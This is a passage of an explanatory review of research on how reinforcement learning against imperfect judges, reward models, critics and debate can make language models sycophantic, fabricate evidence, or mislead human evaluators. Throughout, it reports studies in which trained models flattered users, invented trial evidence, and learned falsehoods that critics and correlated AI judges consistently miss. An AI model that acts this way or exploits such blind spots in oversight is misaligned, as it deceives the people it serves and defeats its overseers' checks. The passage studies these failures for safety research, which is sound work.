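In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured KL divergence at each token position. It peaked within the first two tokens of an answer and stayed small afterwards. Training raised the probability of one opening from 14% to 65% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model, and of another from 4% to 58% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These changes require at least 0.68 and 1.20 nats of KL, respectively, by the two-outcome formula.

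Those few tokens had a large effect. When the researchers forced the untrained Olmo model to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version. The opening gave no information about the problem, but it helped because similar words had introduced worked reasoning in the model's earlier training data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of that data and retrained the model, its accuracy with a "Chicken" opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%.

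The opening seems to matter less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems, where training raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained policy's usual first word, recovered 35% of that gain. Using the trained policy's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%, so the later choices contributed more than the first word.

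The borrowed tokens also changed the text around them. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained policy's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. As the chain rule implies, a large difference in the finished text doesn't require a large divergence at every token.

These findings mean that a falsehood may be hard to catch by watching for divergence at the crucial claim. In the drug example, if most of the divergence fell on an opening such as "Good news", the word "safe" would show very little. In a smaller study of safety, Wang and colleagues found that different openings can also lead a model to refuse or comply with a request.

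A list of suspicious words wouldn't help much either, because the same word can determine the direction of one answer and have no effect on another. The Qwen team found that "the" was among the most common words at high-divergence positions, although most of its appearances showed almost no change.

### How unlikely were the promoted tokens?

Even at the positions that changed most, the policies in the Qwen study usually chose a token that the base model had ranked highly. The policy's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the base model's first choice, and training had changed the probabilities without changing the order. Akgül and colleagues found a similar pattern in four pairs of models. Training changed the first choice at between 1% and about 4% of positions, and the base model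 had ranked the new choice second on average.

A high rank doesn't always mean a high probability. If the reference gives "dangerous" a probability of 99%, "safe" can rank second with only 1%. The Qwen team also looked at probabilities. At high-divergence positions, only about 5% of the DAPO policy's first choices had a probability below 1% under the reference, and almost none of the SimpleRL policy's did. The team add that these rare choices may still matter for performance, since the stronger policy made more of them.

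The other mathematics results suggest that training also favors tokens where the base model is uncertain. *What Broke & Why* reports that the half of tokens where the base model was least certain received 99.8% of the total change. If the reference calls the drugs "safe" 1% of the time and "dangerous" otherwise, the entropy of that choice is only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Training on mathematics seldom changed positions with such low entropy. DAPO did reverse some confident predictions, so training could possibly make "safe" the likely answer, but a false claim that the reference already makes 20% or 30% of the time would be closer to the typical case.

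Other training methods reinforce much less likely tokens. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a second copy of the model the correct solution and measures the probability that this copy assigns to each token the first copy wrote. When the first copy reaches the right answer by itself, the method gives extra credit to the tokens that were less likely under the informed copy. This encourages the model to reach the answer in ways it usually wouldn't.

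On 30 problems that the base model usually failed, the method raised tokens with a starting probability below 0.1% to the top rank more than ten times as often as GRPO did. At high-divergence positions, its policy shared only about half of its 20 most likely tokens with the base model, while the GRPO policy shared around 80%. The method also solved more problems, averaging 22.5% on AIME 2024 with a 4-billion-parameter base model, compared with 15.0% for GRPO.

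Raising a token's probability from 0.1% to 90% adds 5.89 nats of KL at that position, so this is among the changes a KL penalty discourages most. Reinforcement learning therefore need not always favor tokens that were already plausible. A method that rewards unusual choices could make a rare falsehood common more readily than GRPO, if the judge approved of the result.

### Imitation changes more tokens

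Fine-tuning does not always produce sparse changes either. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers instead of rewarding it for its own. When the Qwen team applied it to the same 32-billion-parameter model, they found many more high-divergence positions, spread over the whole answer.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model trained to reason like a program. The paper counts a position as unshifted if the trained model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token, and as shifted if the base model ranked that token below third.

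| Training | Unshifted positions | Shifted positions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 0.2% |

One likely reason is that example answers may contain many tokens that the model was unlikely to produce, and supervised training raises the probability of all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so most tokens are already likely before the update.

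This difference affects how visible a harmful change would be. If someone fine-tuned a model to imitate answers that contained the false claim, the model would probably also copy their vocabulary and layout, which would add to the total divergence. Reinforcement learning can make the same claim common while changing little of the wording, so the harmful change would be especially easy to miss in an average over tokens.

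### Does the pattern carry over to deception?

Most of these studies rewarded correct mathematics, and the changes they measured made answers more accurate. They show that altering a small share of tokens can decide whether an answer succeeds, but not that training makes models dishonest, or that training on a judge's approval changes tokens in the same pattern as training on a program's checks. The swaps can't separate honest from dishonest changes because they measure only changes in the final score.

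Work on chat models comes closer to the case of approval. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced the comparison of token ranks that several later studies use, and applied it to models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. *Nudging* (2024) summarises the result as large shifts at only a small set of positions. *Nudging* also examined chat models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The base model gave its most likely token a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but those positions contained over 80% of the tokens that chat training had changed most.

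A confident warning about the two drugs would be one of the other changes, which make up less than 20% of the total. That is still a sizeable minority, so chat training evidently can overturn choices the base model favoured. However, neither study separates the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning or checks whether the altered tokens made answers more or less truthful.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, studied models trained on preferences alone with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has its own reference model and β. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference was highest in the first tokens of an answer and then fell, much as Wang and colleagues found for mathematics.

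The same team also trained reward models on shortened answers. A reward model trained on the first 40% of each answer scored 76.4% on a standard test of how well such models predict preferences, while one trained on whole answers scored 75.9%. With only the first quarter, the score fell to 69.9%. Much of what distinguished the preferred answers in that data therefore appeared in the first 40%.

For the two drugs, the position of the claim could affect how strongly training favours it. A judge swayed mainly by the opening might score an answer highly if it begins by reassuring the person, and training would make the false claim more common. If the same claim came near the end, after several paragraphs on dosing and side effects, it might barely affect the score. The reward gap would then be close to zero, and the claim would stay about as rare as in the reference policy.

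## When does the reward favour a persuasive falsehood?

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, and the judge's scores determine the direction. The false claim about the two drugs becomes more common only if the judge scores it above the warning. In RLHF, such a preference usually comes from people comparing pairs of answers.

### From comparisons to rewards

Developers fit a reward model so that the differences between its scores match these preferences. The Bradley–Terry model, which earlier served to convert reward gaps into preferences, has this formula:

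probability that people prefer y to z = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(z) − r(y) ) )

If P is the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z, the reward gap r(y) − r(z) equals the log-odds of that preference, ln(P/(1 − P)). When 60% of people prefer the reassuring answer about the drugs to the warning, the reassuring answer's reward is 0.41 higher.

Shapira and colleagues use this relation to trace sycophancy back to the comparisons. They consider prompts in which the user suggests something false, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Comparing two agreeing answers may reveal which is better written, but not how agreement ranks against correction. Only a *mixed pair*, with one answer of each kind, can create a reward gap between the groups. The researchers' bias statistic, B, is an average over mixed pairs of the reference's answers:

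B = average of ln( P/(1 − P) )

Here P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited data, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting answers. If B is positive, then by the covariance theorem weak optimisation makes agreement more common.

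Real preferences may not fit any set of scores. People might prefer answer b to d, d to c and c to b, as in rock, paper, scissors, and no scores can reproduce such a cycle. Shapira's team construct such a case with four answers, where B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)) if, on mixed pairs, the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ and the fitted ones are off by ε on average. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.02, any B above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap. B would reach that level if people preferred the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

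Shapira's team suggest two reasons why people might prefer agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, and some raters do share it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who already has both drugs in the house, for example, probably hopes to read that the combination is safe. The researchers therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do the rating, but they don't test this.

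Stating a falsehood confidently can also raise its reward, even when nobody particularly wants to believe it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that reward models score an answer higher when researchers append a higher stated confidence to it, and that they can rate a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

### Winning most comparisons is not enough

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win any share of the mixed comparisons short of 100% and still have the lower average reward.

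Suppose nine in ten of the reassuring answers about the drugs are well written and beat a warning 60% of the time, while the rest are clumsy and win only 1% of the time. Reassurance then wins 54% of all comparisons. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the well-written answers and −4.60 for the clumsy ones, so the average is −0.09.

That negative average gives almost no protection, for the same reason as in the earlier example of clumsy and persuasive falsehoods. If 1% of the reference's answers are false, the tilt lowers that share only when β is above about 10. At a β of 0.1, it raises the share to 34%.

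### What do public reward models prefer?

Shapira's team measured the gap on trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user made a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored all 128.

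On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was slightly higher for challenges than for guesses, and similar for all three reward models.

The next experiment tested whether these gaps predict how optimisation changes sycophancy. The researchers applied best-of-n sampling to a separate model, given neither instruction. As n grew, its answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

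These results are good evidence about direction, but they don't measure how often a reference model would agree with a user without being instructed to. The researchers fixed the split at 64 to 64, whereas the tilt depends on the natural split. The instruction to support the user may also have produced a warmer and more assertive style, and the study didn't control for length or sentiment. If reward models favour that style rather than the agreement itself, a warm correction would also score well, and the tilt would favour both it and the warm falsehood.

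Newer reward models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looked at questions where a reward model had scored the right answer highest, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often each reward model switched to the wrong answer, as a range over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Lowest rate of switching | Highest rate of switching |
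|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 55% | 87% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 34% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 20% | 37% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 27% | 76% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 12% | 51% |

Within the Skywork-Qwen family, the larger model did better on every set, whereas Shapira's team found no benefit from size among the three models they tested. Even in the best result in the table, a suggestion from the user reversed the score on about one question in eight.

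### A judge with a critic

A judge who can't spot a falsehood alone may do better with help. A critic, usually another AI system, can examine each answer and report its flaws. Alternatively, two AI systems can debate, arguing for different answers while the judge picks a winner. In either case, a falsehood is *exposed* if the judge learns what is wrong with it.

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. The judge accepts 60% of true answers. It accepts 80% of false answers that nobody exposes, because a lying model can write whatever sounds best, and rejects all false answers that are exposed. If the chance of exposure is e, a false answer has an average reward of 0.8 × (1 − e). The reward favours lying when this exceeds 0.6, the average for a true answer, which happens when e is below 25%.

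This threshold assumes that exposure is random and that every false answer is equally likely to be exposed. The policy therefore can't select falsehoods that will escape exposure, and the reward in exp(r/β) is the average that a given answer would earn over many judgments. The 80% win rate of unexposed lies affects the tilt only through that average.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for GRPO. In its model of training with random errors, the outcome depends on J, the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative, with no systematic change at zero. In the debate example, J is 0.6 − 0.8 × (1 − e), which is zero at 25% exposure. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards,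 and accuracy switched from rising to falling as J crossed zero.

The basic model has no KL penalty, so any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy. With a penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy because they shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers. If the reference is right half the time and β is 0.25, training with a perfect judge raises the share of right answers to 98%, while training with a judge whose J is 0.4 raises it to only 83%.

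The model also implies that a rare falsehood spreads slowly at first. In the debate example with no exposure, false answers spread almost 700 times faster when they make up half of all answers than when they make up 1%. A short training run could therefore end before the falsehood becomes common, even though the judge favours it.

### When exposure depends on the answer

A critic is usually more likely to miss falsehoods that are hard to check. If an answer about the two drugs states that trials found no interaction, a critic can look up the trials, but there is little to look up if the answer says that most people take the two together without trouble. The policy can learn to write the second kind of answer.

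The next table compares the two cases, using the win rates from the debate example, a β of 0.04 and a reference that gives false answers 1% of the time. In the middle column, the critic is equally likely to expose any false answer. In the last column, the critic always exposes some kinds of false answer and never exposes the rest.

| Share of the reference's false answers exposed | False answers after the tilt, random exposure | False answers after the tilt, exposure fixed by the answer |
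|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 17% | 57% |
| 25% | 1% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.007% | 43% |
| 90% | practically none | 13% |
| 99% | practically none | 1.5% |

A critic that has a 50% chance of catching any given false answer nearly eliminates falsehood. A critic with the same average catch rate that always misses the same kinds of false answer leaves 43% of answers false. To keep the false share from rising, the second critic would have to catch 99.3% of the reference's false answers. The average catch rate is misleading because it is calculated over the reference's false answers, and the policy stops giving the ones the critic catches, so after the tilt the critic catches almost none of the falsehoods that remain.

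Most critics fall between these extremes and are more likely to expose some falsehoods than others. The tilt makes falsehoods rarer if every false answer has more than a 25% chance of being exposed, but if some have a smaller chance, a low enough β makes those the usual answers. A lie detector used in training has the same limitation when it misses some kinds of falsehood more than others.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and consistent errors by adding them to an otherwise accurate judge of arithmetic problems. When the judge made random errors, training usually took longer but reached a similar accuracy. When the judge consistently accepted wrong answers with a certain feature, accuracy levelled off early or collapsed.

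In one of their experiments, the judge accepted any number within a set distance of the correct one, and the model's accuracy levelled off. They then had the judge accept errors on one side only. This judge made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model trained against it ended up less accurate. A developer choosing between the two judges by initial error rate would have picked the worse one.

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers* that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers, but a policy's answers change during training. The review cites an automated judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. This compares different models, not one model over the course of training, and Gupta and Joshi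 note that nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

Random checks by a reliable judge can help because they can expose any falsehood, including the kinds that the critic misses. Suppose a pharmacologist who is always right replaces the usual judge for a random share f of the answers. A lie that the critic never exposes then earns 0.8 × (1 − f) on average, and the truth earns 0.6 × (1 − f) + f. The truth earns more once f exceeds one in six. Egashira's team tried something similar by switching to a correct judge at regular intervals. Using the correct judge at one step in ten overcame most of the levelling off, but preventing a collapse required it at every second step.

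### Do critics and debates expose falsehoods in practice?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong AI models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and defended it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic reduced the judge's endorsement of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It made no significant difference in the other two.

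The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In one unsuccessful pairing, researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had verified the solution in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The study covered only five pairings, so these conditions are a plausible explanation rather than an established rule. It measured the quality of the verdicts but did not train a policy on them.

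When the critics were wrong, they mostly endorsed bad solutions rather than inventing flaws in good ones. This makes correct solutions less likely to be penalised, but bad solutions that fool the critic reach the judge with its endorsement. Training a policy on the resulting verdicts would create an incentive to produce more of these solutions.

Adding critics doesn't necessarily solve this, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), two models judged the same claims, and 13.3% of the false ones got past both. The correlation between their errors was 0.25. Two critics that each miss 20% of falsehoods would both miss the same 4% if their errors were independent, but 8% at that correlation. Reading the models' internal states instead of their written verdicts cut the 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy,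 since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading AI judges are worth about two independent votes. A large panel can therefore catch most falsehoods but consistently miss certain ones, which the policy can exploit.

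Hearing opposing arguments can help human judges too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single AI adviser. If a judge sides with the truth 70% of the time, arguing for the truth gets more reward on average than arguing against it. Training on such verdicts would therefore favour honest arguments, unless some kinds of false argument did much better than the rest.

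Rhetoric may be one way to make a falsehood more persuasive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as extra length, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using one, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

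The experiment probably understates what a good opponent could do. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, which makes the effect larger than it would be for rhetoric chosen at random. But a policy trained to win would select for persuasive rhetoric in much the same way. Nothing in the results suggests that an honest debater couldn't use the same rhetoric.

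### When the tilt favours honesty

If the judge scores the truth higher than a falsehood, the exponential tilt favours the truth just as strongly. With a β of 0.04 and a warning that scores 0.2 above the false claim, the tilt reduces the claim from 1% of answers to about one in 15,000. This is reliable only if the truth outscores the highest-scoring falsehoods as well as the average one.

A judge can also reward falsehoods without making them more common. MBPP, a set of programming tasks often used in training, comes with about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared small models trained on these tests with models trained on about a hundred tests per task. Nearly half of the errors rewarded in the main experiment were genuinely wrong code. Yet even without a KL penalty, the share of rewarded errors stayed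 flat over 400 training steps in two families of models and declined in the third. Accuracy on new tasks was almost the same with either set of tests.

One likely reason is that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, whether the program is right or wrong. A wrong program that passes therefore earns no more than a right one, whereas a persuasive falsehood can earn more than the truth. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained briefly, so longer training could still turn up errors that are easier to produce than correct code.

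Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task before training and recorded how often they passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This rate predicted where the rewarded errors would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Measuring it required a second, stricter set of tests, which has no ready equivalent for medical advice.

The odds formula implies that a model can stay honest under a biased judge if the reference assigns a high enough probability to the truth. With a critic, the outcome depends on how often the reference produces falsehoods that the judge overrates and the critic misses. In the debate example, the multiplier is 148, so such falsehoods go from one in 100,000 answers to about one in 670.

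A critic that always catches nine in ten of the reference's false answers has the same effect as making the reference give such answers a tenth as often. Either change raises the reward gap needed for most answers to be false by 2.3 × β, or 0.09 in this example. Halving β lowers the gap by more than that, and offsetting it would take a reference 148 times less likely to give the falsehood.

Rarity offers some extra protection in practice. Egashira and colleagues set up the judge to accept any answer that contained one of various short phrases. When a phrase was rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers, it usually became even rarer during training. Correct answers also earned rewards and were far more common.

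The reference model's confidence also has to persist when the user words the question differently. A model that reliably gives the warning when asked a neutral question may do so less reliably when the user adds that they think the drugs are fine together. Training on that second prompt starts from the less reliable answers, and the judge may prefer answers that agree with the user.

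## Do policies optimised for approval or persuasion tell more falsehoods?

In the most direct test so far, policies optimised for persuasion told more falsehoods. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to argue as prosecutors in historical criminal trials. Against a sceptical juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present."

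### A prosecutor rewarded for belief

The trials come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each has a fixed list of evidence that the prosecutor can see but the juror can't. The prosecutor argues for conviction over three rounds. After each round the juror, played by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Wei's team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 trials, using 100 steps of GRPO, and tested them on another 100 trials.

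The fixed list makes falsehoods much easier to count than in an open debate. An auditor, again Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared each argument with the list. A claim counted as fabricated if it introduced a specific fact, such as a named witness, an object or a date, that was not in the evidence. Distortions of real evidence went into a separate category, and unjustified inferences didn't count.

The sceptical juror started at a 10% probability of guilt and was told to discount weak arguments. Training increased the average rise in its belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, close to the maximum of 0.90. By then the smaller model was fabricating something in nearly every trial. When it trained against a neutral juror, which started at 50%, it fabricated something in 73% of trials.

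Some of the fabricated evidence was crude. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained model cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, although the case records end in 1913. A real juror would have dismissed the video, but the simulated juror had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the model had almost no chance of being caught. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well such claims would work on people.

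Human annotators checked the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them, but they could see the verdicts as they reviewed the trials. The trials came from untrained models and from models trained with a penalty for misconduct, so the check didn't include the policies that fabricated the most.

After training, both models also fabricated substantially more on tasks they had not been trained on, in which they played a seller arranging a house viewing or a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model's number of fabrications more than doubled.

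### Did fabrication earn the reward?

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials to find out which behaviour the juror rewarded, recording which of 42 persuasion strategies each trial contained. Some trials used the ordinary prompt, while others told the prosecutor to use a single strategy or gave it the whole list. After adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model, they found that fabrication, misrepresenting evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a rise in the juror's belief. Some legitimate strategies, including appeals to logic, were also positively associated with it.

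The association doesn't prove that the fabrications persuaded the juror, since an argument with an invented witness may also be more forceful in other ways. This matters little under weak optimisation because, by the covariance theorem, a behaviour becomes more common if it correlates with reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward.

Changing the reward gives stronger evidence. In another set of runs, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy (fabrication and ten other kinds of distortion or coercion). After 200 steps, the number of these strategies fell by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. Persuasion still improved, but only by about 27% and 26% respectively. Most of the reduction was in coercion, and distortion was harder to remove.

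### What did the fabrications cost?

Wei and colleagues' run shows that training amplified falsehood. They used a β of 0.01 but don't give the divergence their policies reached, so we can't tell how many nats this took.

A rough calculation gives the minimum divergence. If the untrained model's fabrications follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events, with an average of one per trial, then raising the average to six requires a divergence of at least 6 ln 6 − 5, or 5.8 nats per trial. If the fabrications cluster in some trials, the minimum is lower, at about 2.0 nats for a geometric distribution with the same average. The three arguments total about 1,500 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens, so even 5.8 nats would average only 0.003 nats per token. The real divergence was probably higher, because the policies changed in other ways too.

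If a policy does better than the reference on the penalised objective, its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in reward divided by β. This loose bound is 37 nats for the smaller model and 49 for the larger, ignoring the formatting bonus. GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards weakens the penalty, so the true bounds may be higher.

A β of 0.01 is a weak penalty when the reward is a probability. If the reference used a particular fabrication in 1% of trials, the tilt would make it the majority choice once it raised the juror's final belief by 4.6 percentage points. If the reference used it in one trial in a million, the threshold would be 13.8 points. The untrained models already fabricated about once per trial, so this experiment tests the amplification of a common falsehood rather than a rare one.

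### Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies

Selection for persuasion had a much milder effect on truthfulness when the audience was human. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to change their mind. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

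One part of the study used a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the program drew at least 12 replies from the persuading model and showed the participant the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n sampling with a reward model. The persuading model's weights stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy had to come from choosing among replies it could already write.

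Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection increased the persuasion of two open Llama 3.1 models by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points and added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and made no significant difference to persuasion.

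GPT-4o with search rated the accuracy of the claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, which is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations.

In the experiment with the open models, Hackenburg and colleagues drew 12 candidates, so the best-of-n bound on KL divergence is ln 12 − 11/12, or 1.57 nats per turn. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, and the participants' messages add no divergence, so the total for an average conversation is at most about 11 nats.

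In principle, 11 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million falsehood the usual answer. But best-of-12 can't use the whole budget on one reply, because it can make any given reply at most 12 times as likely. A one-in-a-million claim would therefore appear no more than 12 times in a million at that turn. A trained policy doesn't have this limit and could use all 11 nats on one sentence.

The loss of accuracy would have needed very little of this budget. If 30% of claims were inaccurate to begin with, raising that share by 2.22 percentage points takes about 0.001 nats per claim.

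One reason for the small effect is that false claims were apparently no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with a prompt that simply asked for facts and evidence, but persuasion didn't increase significantly. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no positive association with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product. On that reading, the reward favoured replies with many claims, and those replies happened to contain more errors.

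The study found larger drops in accuracy between model versions and between prompts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were trained differently, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how, so the drop can't be traced to a particular reward. A prompt to argue with facts and evidence lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. These drops came from changing the model's instructions rather than optimising it against a reward, and in KL terms a new prompt changes the reference policy itself.

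Selection also had less effect on models that their developers had already trained heavily, adding only 0.63 points of persuasion on average. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Preference optimisation doesn't always make a model more persuasive, either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political issues. Supervised training on persuasive arguments made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. Further training on preferred and rejected arguments, with a KL penalty, added only 0.03, which wasn't statistically significant.

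That training may have been too weak to have an effect. Its loss function sets a fixed target for the log-ratio that the preferred argument should gain over the rejected one, and the settings that Dalmiere and colleagues tried put this target between 0.6 and 3.3 nats. They chose among the settings by how coherent the output was, not how persuasive. Their measure may also have been insensitive, since GPT-4's arguments did no better than a neutral text. The study measured attitude change, so it gives no evidence about truthfulness.

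### Equally wrong but more convincing

Training can make a model mislead more people without making more of its answers false. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

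The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the first and last rows are 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

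The two-outcome formula doesn't capture this result. If the share of false answers stays the same, the formula gives a minimum of zero nats, however much more convincing those answers have become. The wording of the false answers has changed, and the earlier decomposition counts that change as D(false). In the drug example, the equivalent would be a policy that still made the false claim 1% of the time but worded it so that more people believed it.

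Both the original and the trained QuALITY models invented evidence. The original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model supported its answers with plausible but invented statistics and quotations. On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people wrote. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests.

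For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on a correct reward, which checked the actual answer or ran every test. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

Researchers dispute how far the QuALITY result applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the result may be due to major bugs. The code cut each passage so short that in more than 85% of cases the policy probably couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

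Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, but it stayed near chance when they restored the cuts to the passage. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. The original team defends the cuts by saying that human judges with limited time can't read long documents either.

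The dispute is useful for the KL argument because training favoured the truth when the judge could check the passage, but the reward could only favour a convincing style when neither the policy nor the judge had enough information. The doctor's patient also lacks the information to judge what is true, as does any judge who knows no pharmacology.

Wen and colleagues don't give a KL coefficient, so their results can't be converted into nats.

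### Lies for a small share of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, and some harmful behaviour that the model had rarely shown became common. The model had already had safety training and beforehand behaved well in most of their tests. The simulated users talked to it and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on the best and worst conversations, then collected new ones and repeated the process.

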